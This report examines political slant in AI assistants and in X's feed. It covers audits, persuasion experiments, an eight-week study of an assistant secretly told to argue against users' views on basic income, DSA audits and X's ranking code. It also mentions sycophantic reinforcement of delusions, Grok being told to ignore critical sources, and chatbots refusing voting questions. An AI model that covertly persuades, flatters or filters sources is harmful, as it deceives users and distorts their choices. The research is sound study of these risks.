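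The error doesn't always go in the same direction either. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 long conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. When the researchers retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Auditors therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results.

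The chat apps refused Convovo's voting question, even though the API versions often answered it. This difference matters for the Japanese study, which used only the API, and for the American source study, which used it for five of its six models. A Japanese voter who asked an app might have got a summary of several parties instead of one party's name, so the 98-point swings may not describe what voters saw.

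API tests are still useful for comparing issues and models under identical conditions, and 160 volunteers could hardly have sent 36,300 questions through their own accounts. Researchers could sensibly run the large test through the API and repeat a sample of it in real accounts, using volunteers or whatever access the EU's Digital Services Act provides.

### What remains with the company

Users seem to have the most influence over the frame of an election answer, mainly because they choose the issue. Two people on the Japanese left with the same views could hear about different parties because one asked about the constitution and the other about the consumption tax. But this influence falls short of control, because ChatGPT's memory draws on old conversations that people never meant as political instructions, and OpenAI decides how it does so.

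Publishers' influence depends more on circumstances and is probably greatest on obscure subjects and in countries where AI software can access few reliable sources. Much of it may also work slowly, through training, which would make it hard for a publisher to use during a campaign.

Models from different companies treated the same Japanese voters differently, which shows the companies' influence. When a voter wanted to keep the constitution unchanged, Gemini named the JCP about 39% of the time and both versions of Grok did so at least 98% of the time. GPT-5 Mini refused to advise 38% of the voters who wanted fewer foreign workers, while Grok refused nobody. Allowing Grok to search X had a smaller effect. The LDP lost 1.4 points and the JCP lost 1.0, while Reiwa gained the most, at 1.9 points.

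These companies may not have intended any of these effects, but only they can change them for every user at once. They can also overrule publishers directly. The 2025 instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump excluded those publishers even if their websites were open.

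## The eight-week chatbot experiment: whether slanted answers change opinions

The audits in Japan, Brazil and the United States measured only what assistants wrote, so they can't show whether the answers changed readers' opinions. In experiments, people who read a slanted answer usually shift a little towards it, and people shift a lot after talking to a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. But in the longest test so far, an assistant with a hidden political aim barely changed its users' opinions over eight weeks. That result is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of slanted answers when users raise political questions themselves.

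### Slant that nobody intended

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account. Others read a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher, as a liberal, or as a conservative. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

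Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summary averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 SD. Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal version moved readers 0.28 SD to the left and the conservative version moved them 0.13 SD to the right. The slant in the ordinary summary therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal version.

The 0.14 SD difference shows that the two accounts affected readers differently, but it doesn't show which was closer to neutral, because Wikipedia may have its own slant. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, calls the effects modest but says they "could compound" for frequent users. That is possible, but participants answered right after reading two summaries, so the effects could equally have faded by the next day.

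### Slant on instruction

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans chat with either a deliberately slanted version of GPT-3.5, liberal or conservative, or a neutral one. Participants weren't told which version they had. One task covered obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. About 81% of participants' first messages simply asked what the subject was.

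On causes that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot moved members of both parties to the right. The liberal chatbot moved them no further left than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one had already moved them left. On conservative causes, the liberal chatbot reduced support among members of both parties.

In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

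The researchers also found that all three chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques but framed the budget differently. The conservative one stressed "the safety of our citizens", while the liberal one talked about "a more equitable society". This is unusually direct evidence that slant can work through framing, although the researchers didn't vary the framing alone.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came closer to doing so. They showed 2,004 Americans mock search pages about raw milk, fluoridated water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results, split evenly between benefits, harms and neutral information. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms, with all its information taken from the results.

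The benefit summaries moved attitudes by 0.25 SD and the harm summaries by 0.27 SD in the opposite direction. Only the harm summaries clearly changed support for restrictive policies, by 0.23 SD. Choosing which arguments to include was enough to change opinions, even though the omitted arguments were on the same page. But participants couldn't click on the results and answered immediately, and views on raw milk may be easier to change than views on abortion.

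### Chatbots that try to persuade

An owner who wants to change minds can also tell the model to argue. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 models to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Across conditions, the conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

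Models were most persuasive when they supplied many checkable claims, rather than telling stories or appealing to the user's morals. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But the same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

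Adapting arguments to the individual added less than one point, which suggests that an assistant's memory of a user is a fairly weak means of persuasion. Post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, and only OpenAI could have produced that difference.

These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the participants were paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through such an argument in ordinary life.

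### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built one with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants could import their preferences from the assistant they already used. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

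- 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction for eight weeks.
- 1,106 people used the assistant without the instruction.
- 632 people also used it without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. The instruction was to add a sentence or two against the user's existing view of UBI, "at most once per conversation, briefly, and only when it fits organically". The researchers paid each participant $4 for every week with at least ten conversations.

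The researchers expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested conversation topics about money, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks. The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations.

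| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Shift towards the side argued** | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| **95% confidence interval** | −0.000 to 0.069 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| **Shift on a five-point scale** | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| **Shift in support for $1,500 a month for every adult** | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The effect of the hidden arguments is only just distinguishable from zero. Seven weekly surveys showed no clear effect at any point and no sign of one building up, which counts slightly against Karell's suggestion that small effects compound. But most people saw too few arguments for this to be a strong test. People who got arguments for UBI averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those who got arguments against it averaged 1.8.

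Timing exaggerates the contrast between the two columns. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, but some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 0.13 to 0.15 SD would remain after a month, still roughly four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

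### The effect on people who saw an argument

The 0.034 SD averages over everyone in the group, including the 40% who never saw a mention of UBI. Dividing by the share who did gives a rough effect per exposed person:

effect per exposed person = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This works only if assignment to the group changed opinions solely through those mentions. That is plausible but not certain, since a model instructed to favour UBI could also discuss taxes or poverty differently without mentioning UBI.

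The 60% also includes mentions that didn't argue the assigned side. Velez and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure, the share of people who received at least one argument for that side. Being assigned to the group raised this share by 51 percentage points among people who took the final survey, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD per person reached (0.000 to 0.136).

Rarity accounts for only about a factor of two (0.034 to 0.068) of the tenfold difference between hidden and open persuasion. The remaining factor of about five (0.068 to 0.36) must come from weaker arguments, the passage of time or both. Sentences about UBI totalled a median of 54 words per conversation in the hidden version and 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations suggested many natural openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but their opinions didn't shift any further.

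Some of the difference may be due to the effect fading over time. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 SD. The researchers didn't randomise who had recent openings, so this is only a hint that the effect faded.

### Comparing the assistant with X's feed

In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched on X's algorithmic feed became 0.12 SD more conservative on current issues, about three and a half times the assistant's effect of 0.034 SD. These figures are comparable because both are intention-to-treat effects. The assistant's effect of 0.057 SD per exposed person shouldn't be compared directly with the feed's 0.12 SD, since it leaves out people the assistant never reached.

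| | X's feed | Assistant with hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **What changed** | The order and selection of all posts | One or two sentences about one policy |
| **People** | X users who had been on the chronological feed | Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota |
| **Duration** | About seven weeks | Eight weeks |
| **Contact** | Whenever they used the feed | At least once for 60% of people |
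| **Opinions measured** | Many policy and news questions | Three questions about UBI |
| **Direction of the shift** | More conservative | Against each person's earlier view |

It is not quite certain which of the two effects is larger. The gap between the estimates is 0.086 SD, with a rough confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.18 if the estimates are independent. The feed's effect appeared only among people who switched the algorithm on, not among those who switched it off.

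Standard deviations put different surveys on a common scale, but they do not measure how important the opinions are. A shift across many current issues probably matters more in an election than the same shift on UBI alone. The researchers chose UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move, so a hidden instruction about abortion might have changed opinions even less.

The comparison supports only the conclusion that a restrained instruction about one policy did not move people more than an ordinary ranked feed did. It doesn't show that assistants influence people less than feeds, because X's algorithm affected everything its users saw, while the instruction left the assistant's other answers unchanged. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers on the X experiment, points out in PsyPost (2026) that effects of around 0.1 SD are small by convention, but that people use these products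 for years. Her point applies to both feeds and assistants.

### How often people bring up politics

An assistant has its best chance to influence people when they raise a political subject themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in 0.51% of them, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion.

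Earlier data look similar. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the AI and democracy newsletter Free Systems, reports that politics made up about half a percent of Americans' conversations with Claude in April and May. It ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice. The political share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May.

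Under a broader definition, the share is much higher, with 5.75% of conversations in the September data touching on politics, public policy or social issues. According to Free Systems, Facebook executives used to describe political content as only about 6% of what users saw, which did little to calm worries about Facebook. The two percentages measure different things, but by this standard Claude is not obviously less political than Facebook was.

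People in the hidden-instruction group had about 65 conversations each during the experiment. If 5.75% of those were broadly political, each person had between three and four political conversations on average, compared with roughly two in which the assistant mentioned UBI. The number probably varied widely, with a few people discussing politics often and many never doing so. All these usage figures come from Claude or the researchers' platform, and ChatGPT has far more users.

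### How far the reassuring result goes

Velez and colleagues conclude that hidden persuasion involves a trade-off, because an owner whose assistant rarely raises politics will have little effect, but users will notice if it does so often. Compared with users of the unmodified assistant, users of the slanted assistant were 0.13 SD more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more likely to call it biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they sent about as many messages during the study, when they were being paid.

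This is convincing for an instruction to slip one opinion into unrelated conversations, as someone did far more crudely with Grok in May 2025. It is less convincing for slanted answers to political questions, because the owner doesn't need to change the subject. A slant across all political topics could affect most of the 5.75% of conversations without any answer looking out of place.

Before the UBI test, the researchers ran a pilot on the same platform about whether social media is good for mental health. When users raised the subject, one version of the assistant stressed the benefits and phrased its web searches to find more of them, while the other gave a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss the topic. The opinions of those assigned the one-sided version moved 0.17 SD in its direction, five times the effect of the hidden UBI arguments. The shift was 0.10 SD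 three weeks later. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

The pilot is closer to ordinary framing than the main experiment, because the assistant selected what to stress when answering a question. It was not preregistered, and without the payment far fewer people would have raised the topic. The pilot still suggests that one-sided answers can move opinions noticeably once people ask, and that the shift fades unless something renews it. An assistant that people consult every week could renew it, but no experiment has tested that.

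Velez and colleagues reply that a broad slant would give auditors more chances to detect it. That is true, but detection doesn't always lead to correction. People have kept using OpenAI's models despite published tests that found a left-wing lean, and disagreement among testers makes any finding easier for a company to dispute.

Other features of the experiment could have made the effect smaller than a determined company would achieve. The researchers changed only the system prompt, although post-training can make a model more persuasive. They had another model remove closing paragraphs that forced in a mention of UBI. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. Some features could have made the effect larger, including the payments, the added economics stories and the choice of an easy subject.

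The participants also differed from typical voters. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters, and about one in 1,100 enrolled (4,423 people). Of those in the experiment, 16% were registered Republicans, compared with 31% of registered voters in the three states. Participants also voted more often than average, and politically engaged people are usually harder to persuade.

An experiment on UBI is a poor guide to what happens when an undecided voter asks for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a Los Angeles Democrat who was torn between two candidates for mayor when Claude recommended one. Such requests are very rare, but the people who make them want help with a decision and may be about to vote. The effect on a hypothetical UBI ballot was 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the experiment can't rule out a shift that could decide a close race.

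### Do warnings help?

A warning before the conversation usually makes people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (37% to 60%). The warnings did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. Adding which way the model would argue to the warning made no detectable difference.

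*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a more partisan warning on 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT tried to correct each participant's mistaken economic belief, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. A strong version of this message made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, and a milder version made it 23% less persuasive. Participants who saw the strong version wrote more and argued more, so they weren't just ignoring the chatbot.

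In that experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and relayed the consensus among academic economists, so the warning also made people less likely to correct mistaken beliefs. Among people who saw no warning, 34% completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw the strong warning. A politician who calls an assistant biased could make its accurate answers less convincing too.

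People who notice a chatbot's bias without being warned may still be swayed by it. Of the people who used a slanted chatbot in the study by Fisher and colleagues, 54% recognised its bias, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. This is only weak evidence against warnings, because the researchers couldn't randomise who noticed the bias, the sample was small, and some people may have noticed only after the conversation had influenced them. The warning experiments were randomised and are better evidence, so warnings probably do work, at least for one conversation straight afterwards. People might soon stop reading a notice that appeared every day.

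Low trust in AI does not reliably protect people from biased answers either. Xu and colleagues found that AI summaries mostly influenced people more if they trusted AI more. But *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), an experiment on ranked-choice voting, found that biased answers had less effect on people who already trusted AI. It also found that the bias of the information strongly affected opinions, while flattering the user had a smaller effect.

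### When influence might be a good thing

Someone who learns how a tax credit works may reasonably change their mind about it, and researchers who measure only the size of the shift can't distinguish this from manipulation. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed comparing assistants' effect on opinions with that of deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. The idea is that people with opposing politics could accept this process as fair without agreeing on what conclusion it should reach.

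Researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, without telling the models to persuade anyone. Averaged by proposal, opinions tended to shift in the same way as in earlier deliberative polls. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern.

However, the deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while conversations with the models left it essentially unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than fellow citizens do, but they did not test this. The six models also had similar effects on opinions, even though other tests have found differences in slant between companies. Perhaps those differences matter less to readers than to auditors, or perhaps they didn't show up in conversations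 about these proposals.

A match with the polls is mildly reassuring about the direction of influence, but it doesn't show that people changed their minds for equally good reasons. Someone also has to choose what goes into the polls' briefings, which raises the same framing problem. The method needs a recent poll on each subject, so the researchers had to leave out immigration because the earlier results were out of date.

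More than half of the 65 proposals were about how chatbots should behave, including whether they should use people's past conversations. The companies that make the models have a direct interest in what people think of those proposals. Hewitt and colleagues find it especially worrying if a model moves people away from the result of a deliberative poll in a way that benefits its maker.

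## X under the EU Digital Services Act: what audits of feed ranking can see

Most of what researchers know about X's ranking comes from comparing feeds or surveying users, without the company's help. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives officials, paid auditors and some researchers a way to get information from inside the company. So far it has produced many reports on how platforms document their risks, but very little on how ranking affects political debate. X has voluntarily published much of its code, but not the models and settings that determine which posts come first.

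### The duties, article by article

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and enforces the rules against them. The designated services include X, TikTok, Meta's platforms and, since August 2026, ChatGPT (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

| Article | What the company must do | What this can show about a feed |
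|---|---|---|
| **27** | State the main ranking parameters in plain language | Which signals count, though rarely how much |
| **34** | Assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them | Whether the company thinks its ranking harms elections or civic discourse |
| **35** | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | What it changed in response |
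| **37** | Pay for an independent audit every year | Whether an outsider accepts the company's account |
| **38** | Offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling | A baseline for comparison |
| **40** | Explain its systems to regulators on request, and give vetted researchers non-public data | Internal settings and records |

Article 34 requires X to consider the design of its recommender systems, but the Act doesn't define how much political skew is too much. In the 2023 experiment, X's algorithmic feed showed American users more conservative posts than the chronological feed did. X must decide whether a similar skew endangers civic discourse in Europe, and its auditor must then decide whether X assessed that risk properly.

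Even the simpler duties need interpretation. Facebook and Instagram offer a feed without profiling, but campaigners complained that the setting reset after users chose it. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that the auditor, EY, did not mention this problem. An option that keeps resetting gives users little choice, especially since most people stay with the default.

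*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes a cycle in which the company publishes its risk report with the audit and must respond in a further report to any recommendations. The Commission can demand information, open an investigation and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In July 2025, researchers gained a formal procedure for requesting internal data (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

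### How outsiders audit a feed

Researchers who lack internal data often scrape posts or ask volunteers to donate data. Scraping, which means collecting posts automatically, doesn't show what the platform served to a particular person. Donated data, which the X experiment collected with a browser extension, does show real feeds. But each volunteer's feed reflects years of their own behaviour, which is hard to separate from the algorithm's choices.

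Test accounts give researchers more control. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 accounts with assigned interests, such as right-wing politics or cooking. Each account spent a day searching for its topic, then up to 15 days on the "For You" page, where a language model decided which videos to watch and like. On American politics, the feed drifted towards left-leaning videos that opposed right-wing politics. Earlier audits had found that TikTok pushed users to the right or reinforced their existing views. News events and differences in how the accounts behaved may each explain some of the disagreement.

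Morosini and colleagues addressed part of this problem in their audit of X by giving several accounts the same political character and changing only the age, gender or location visible to X. These changes made little difference on average across all the accounts. Within particular types of voter, however, significant effects were about twice as common as expected by chance and went in different directions, so an audit that reports only averages could miss them.

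These methods can show that a feed is skewed, but not which part of the system caused the skew. Code audits could help identify the cause, but they are rare. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that examined source code directly, and that audit covered news apps.

### What the official audits concluded

Accounting firms do most of the audits under Article 37. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19, published in 2024. Most of their opinions on systemic risk were positive, often with comments. But the auditors mainly checked procedures, such as whether a company had documented its risks and listed a response to each. A company can pass that check without anyone measuring whether its ranking favours a political party.

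EY acknowledged this limit in its audit of YouTube. In a passage Holznagel quotes, EY refused to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" because algorithms may not always work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. These risks seem like a good reason to test the algorithms.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round, with 23 services:

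| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider what influences them, including ranking (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce them (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The second round of audits produced no negative opinions on Articles 27 and 38, compared with 13% to 25% the year before. But KPMG also reports that many platforms still explained too little about how they weight their ranking parameters. Without the weights, readers can learn little from a list of parameters about which posts a feed favours.

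FTI Consulting, which conducted X's first audit, gave the only negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35. It found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommender system affected systemic risks. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but limit their reach, and FTI objected that X treated this only as a safeguard when it could also create risks. X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation.

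### Vague standards and the auditors' reply

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) traces the weakness to methods borrowed from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, interview managers and check a control at one moment. That works for financial controls, which should operate the same way from day to day, but a feed changes with each user's behaviour. The paper proposes that auditors simulate users and record what the platform shows each one.

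They also warn against relying on a platform's own explanations. In an earlier study they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts that had never commented on anything.

Undefined terms make the audits hard to compare. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* argues that results depend on which firm does the audit and how it defines the key terms. Holznagel found that EY often copied the text of the law as its test and added Meta's own definitions. Meta therefore helped define the standard for its own audit, and its contract with EY excluded "opinions of legal interpretation" by EY.

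The auditors blame the law. KPMG describes Articles 34 and 35 as broad and subjective, and sees a need for more guidance. The auditors' industry group also advises its members to withhold many conclusions while the Commission is investigating, because officials may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also hold back because they fear liability, since the Commission could later contradict a published opinion.

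The request for guidance is reasonable, because an accountant has no obvious way to decide how much a feed may favour one side. Solarova and colleagues accept that very rigid standards would suit some platforms badly. Auditors have a weaker case for withholding conclusions. They rarely have all the evidence, and they could state what they found and what might change it. FTI reached conclusions on X during an investigation. If auditors withhold conclusions whenever the Commission investigates, the public loses an independent opinion on the platforms where it is most needed.

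KPMG, itself one of the auditors, also points to progress. Positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. But these percentages exclude duties on which the auditor withheld a conclusion, so they improve when a negative opinion is replaced by a withheld one. This happened with X's systemic risk duties when it changed auditors.

A third round of reports came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library where people can search the reports across companies and years. This should make the reports easier to compare, but it can't make up for tests that the auditors never ran.

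### Tracing a post back through X's code

X first released parts of its recommender code in 2023 and updated them in September 2025. The DSA did not require either release. In a paper published in November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) of the University of St. Gallen audited the updated code to see how much an outsider could learn from it.

The release has some 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. Bekavac and Mayer instead worked backwards from the timeline that users see:

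1. They used X's help pages and public statements to list the parts to inspect.
2. They started with the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to those parts.
3. They set aside code that the current feed never calls.
4. They traced each remaining signal to its source, or to the point where the released code ran out.
5. They graded how much of each part they could inspect, and recorded every missing piece as a dead end.

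The third step showed that 36 references to undefined settings were in code left over from 2023. An auditor who skipped this step could have wrongly reported them as hidden controls in the current feed.

| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **I: fully inspectable** | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| **II: parameter-dependent** | The logic, but not the values in use | The weights on predicted likes and replies |
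| **III: interface only** | That the code calls a hidden model, and what comes back | The ranking model and Grok's labels |
| **IV: opaque** | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts that can get extra routes into feeds |

Suppose a paying subscriber with a blue checkmark writes a reply, and X considers showing it to someone who doesn't follow them. The reply is one of about 1,700 candidates. An external model predicts how likely the reader is to react in each of 15 ways, and the code combines the predictions:

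score = (w₁ × P₁ + w₂ × P₂ + …) × 0.75 × 0.75

X's released code lowers a post's score once if the reader doesn't follow the author and again if the post is a reply. Each reduction multiplies the score by 0.75 by default, so together they leave about 56% of the original, though X can use another value. The release sets all the engagement weights to zero, so running the formula with the published values gives every post a score of zero. The well-known figure that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like comes from a document X published in 2023, and the 2025 code doesn't show whether it still applies.

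Whether an author pays for a subscription may also affect how X ranks their posts. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of posts from paying accounts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. X no longer applies those boosts, but the hidden ranking model still receives the author's verification status. Outsiders can't tell whether that status raises a post's score, lowers it or has no effect.

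Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in the code that serves the current feed. They include the ranking models, the live weights, the prompts and definitions behind Grok's labels, and an entire video product. The parts that filter and rank posts mostly fall into the two tiers least open to inspection.

Some secrecy is defensible, since publishing all its spam rules would help spammers avoid them. But outsiders can't tell from the release which omissions are necessary. They also can't confirm that X runs the same code, just as they can't confirm from a prompt on GitHub what Grok receives. X published a rewritten version in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse, so the 13 dead ends may not match the current system.

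The audit is probably most useful as a list of things to request. Article 40 neither mentions nor excludes source code. A vetted researcher could ask for the live weights, or for the model's scores on the same posts with the author's verification switched on and off. Combined with test accounts, such data could show whether a skew comes from the weights, paid verification or the choice of candidate posts.

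### Grok inside the feed

The 2025 update added Grok to X's moderation and ranking, so X's feed now depends partly on a language model whose prompts and weights are hidden. The code can attach 13 labels and scores to each post, for things such as spam, violence, low quality and "slop". Some go to filters that remove posts, and others go to the ranking model. The released code turns this layer off by default and doesn't show whether it is on in X's live system. But *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that Grok was already ranking both the "For You" and "Following" feeds by November 2025.

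If so, auditors can no longer assume that the "Following" feed is an unranked baseline. The comparison in the 2023 experiment depended on that feed being chronological.

Parts of the older system were also hidden, but researchers could see the design of the classifiers that flagged abusive posts. With Grok, the code receives a label such as "low quality" without the definition behind it. If X's staff control that definition through a prompt, they could change it as quickly as xAI changed Grok's answers in 2025, but without any odd replies to reveal the change. There is no evidence that they have used the definition to favour a political side.

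One of Grok's labels classifies a post's politics, with values that include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. The code can also record how many left, right and neutral posts each user was served, if X turns that logging on. These records would be very useful for auditing the feed for political skew, but they would raise a privacy problem because they could reveal a user's politics.

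Releasing the prompts and weights would help, but auditors would also need Grok's stored labels to fully reproduce the system's results. X stores the labels when Grok first creates them, and the model might label the same post differently if an auditor ran it again.

### Which posts language models choose

Pagan and colleagues tested how language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose posts. In each of 5,400 trials, a model was given 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and picked ten. (The models picked 54,000 posts in total, not the 540,000 reported in the paper, which is the number of posts shown.) The instructions ranged from "Rank these posts" to requests for informative, popular or engaging posts.

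All three models tended to choose posts that were more polarising than the pool as a whole. Of the six instructions, the plain one to rank the posts produced the second-strongest preference for polarising posts, after one that asked for posts that would provoke debate. An instruction that mentions no goal is therefore not neutral, because the ranking then reflects preferences from the model's training.

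On the X posts, the models also favoured left-leaning authors, although they saw only the text and not who wrote it.

| Authors | Share of the pool | Share of the models' picks |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 17.9% | About 27% |
| Right-leaning | 43.4% | About 39% |

Pagan and colleagues write that this inverts the political make-up of the pool, but right-leaning authors still had the largest share. The skew may be indirect, because the models favored posts about news and social issues over posts about daily life, and left-leaning authors in this sample may have written more of the former. The researchers also had to infer authors' politics with other language models, which left more than a third of the authors unclassified.

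This lean is the opposite of the one that earlier studies found in X's feed, so using a language model to rank posts could change the direction in which a feed leans without anyone intending it. But the study didn't test Grok, and the models had no information about individual users or past engagement. The lean also depended on the instruction. When the researchers asked for popular posts, the advantage for left-leaning authors almost disappeared. When they asked for engaging posts, which is closer to how X ranks posts, right-leaning authors were no longer under-represented.

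### The cases against X and Grok

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its systemic risk duties. Two years later it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. The fine was for the misleading design of the blue checkmark, a deficient advertising archive and barriers to researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern how X ranks posts, and the investigation into X's compliance with its systemic risk duties continued.

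X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case, and that the Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine. The Commission has also approved X's plan for correcting the violations (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). Better access for researchers could matter more for political framing than the fine, because it would let them check the feed without relying on X's own reports.

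The Commission has gone further with TikTok, issuing a preliminary finding on 6 November 2026 that the company had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk that its "For You" feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar, harmful videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, expects the reasoning to affect other large platforms with similar feeds. The finding shows that officials can apply Articles 34 and 35 to the design of a ranking system, a subject on which TikTok's first auditor had withheld its conclusions. But the finding is about harm to mental health and body image. A case about political skew would be harder, because the posts are usually lawful and people disagree about what a balanced feed would contain.

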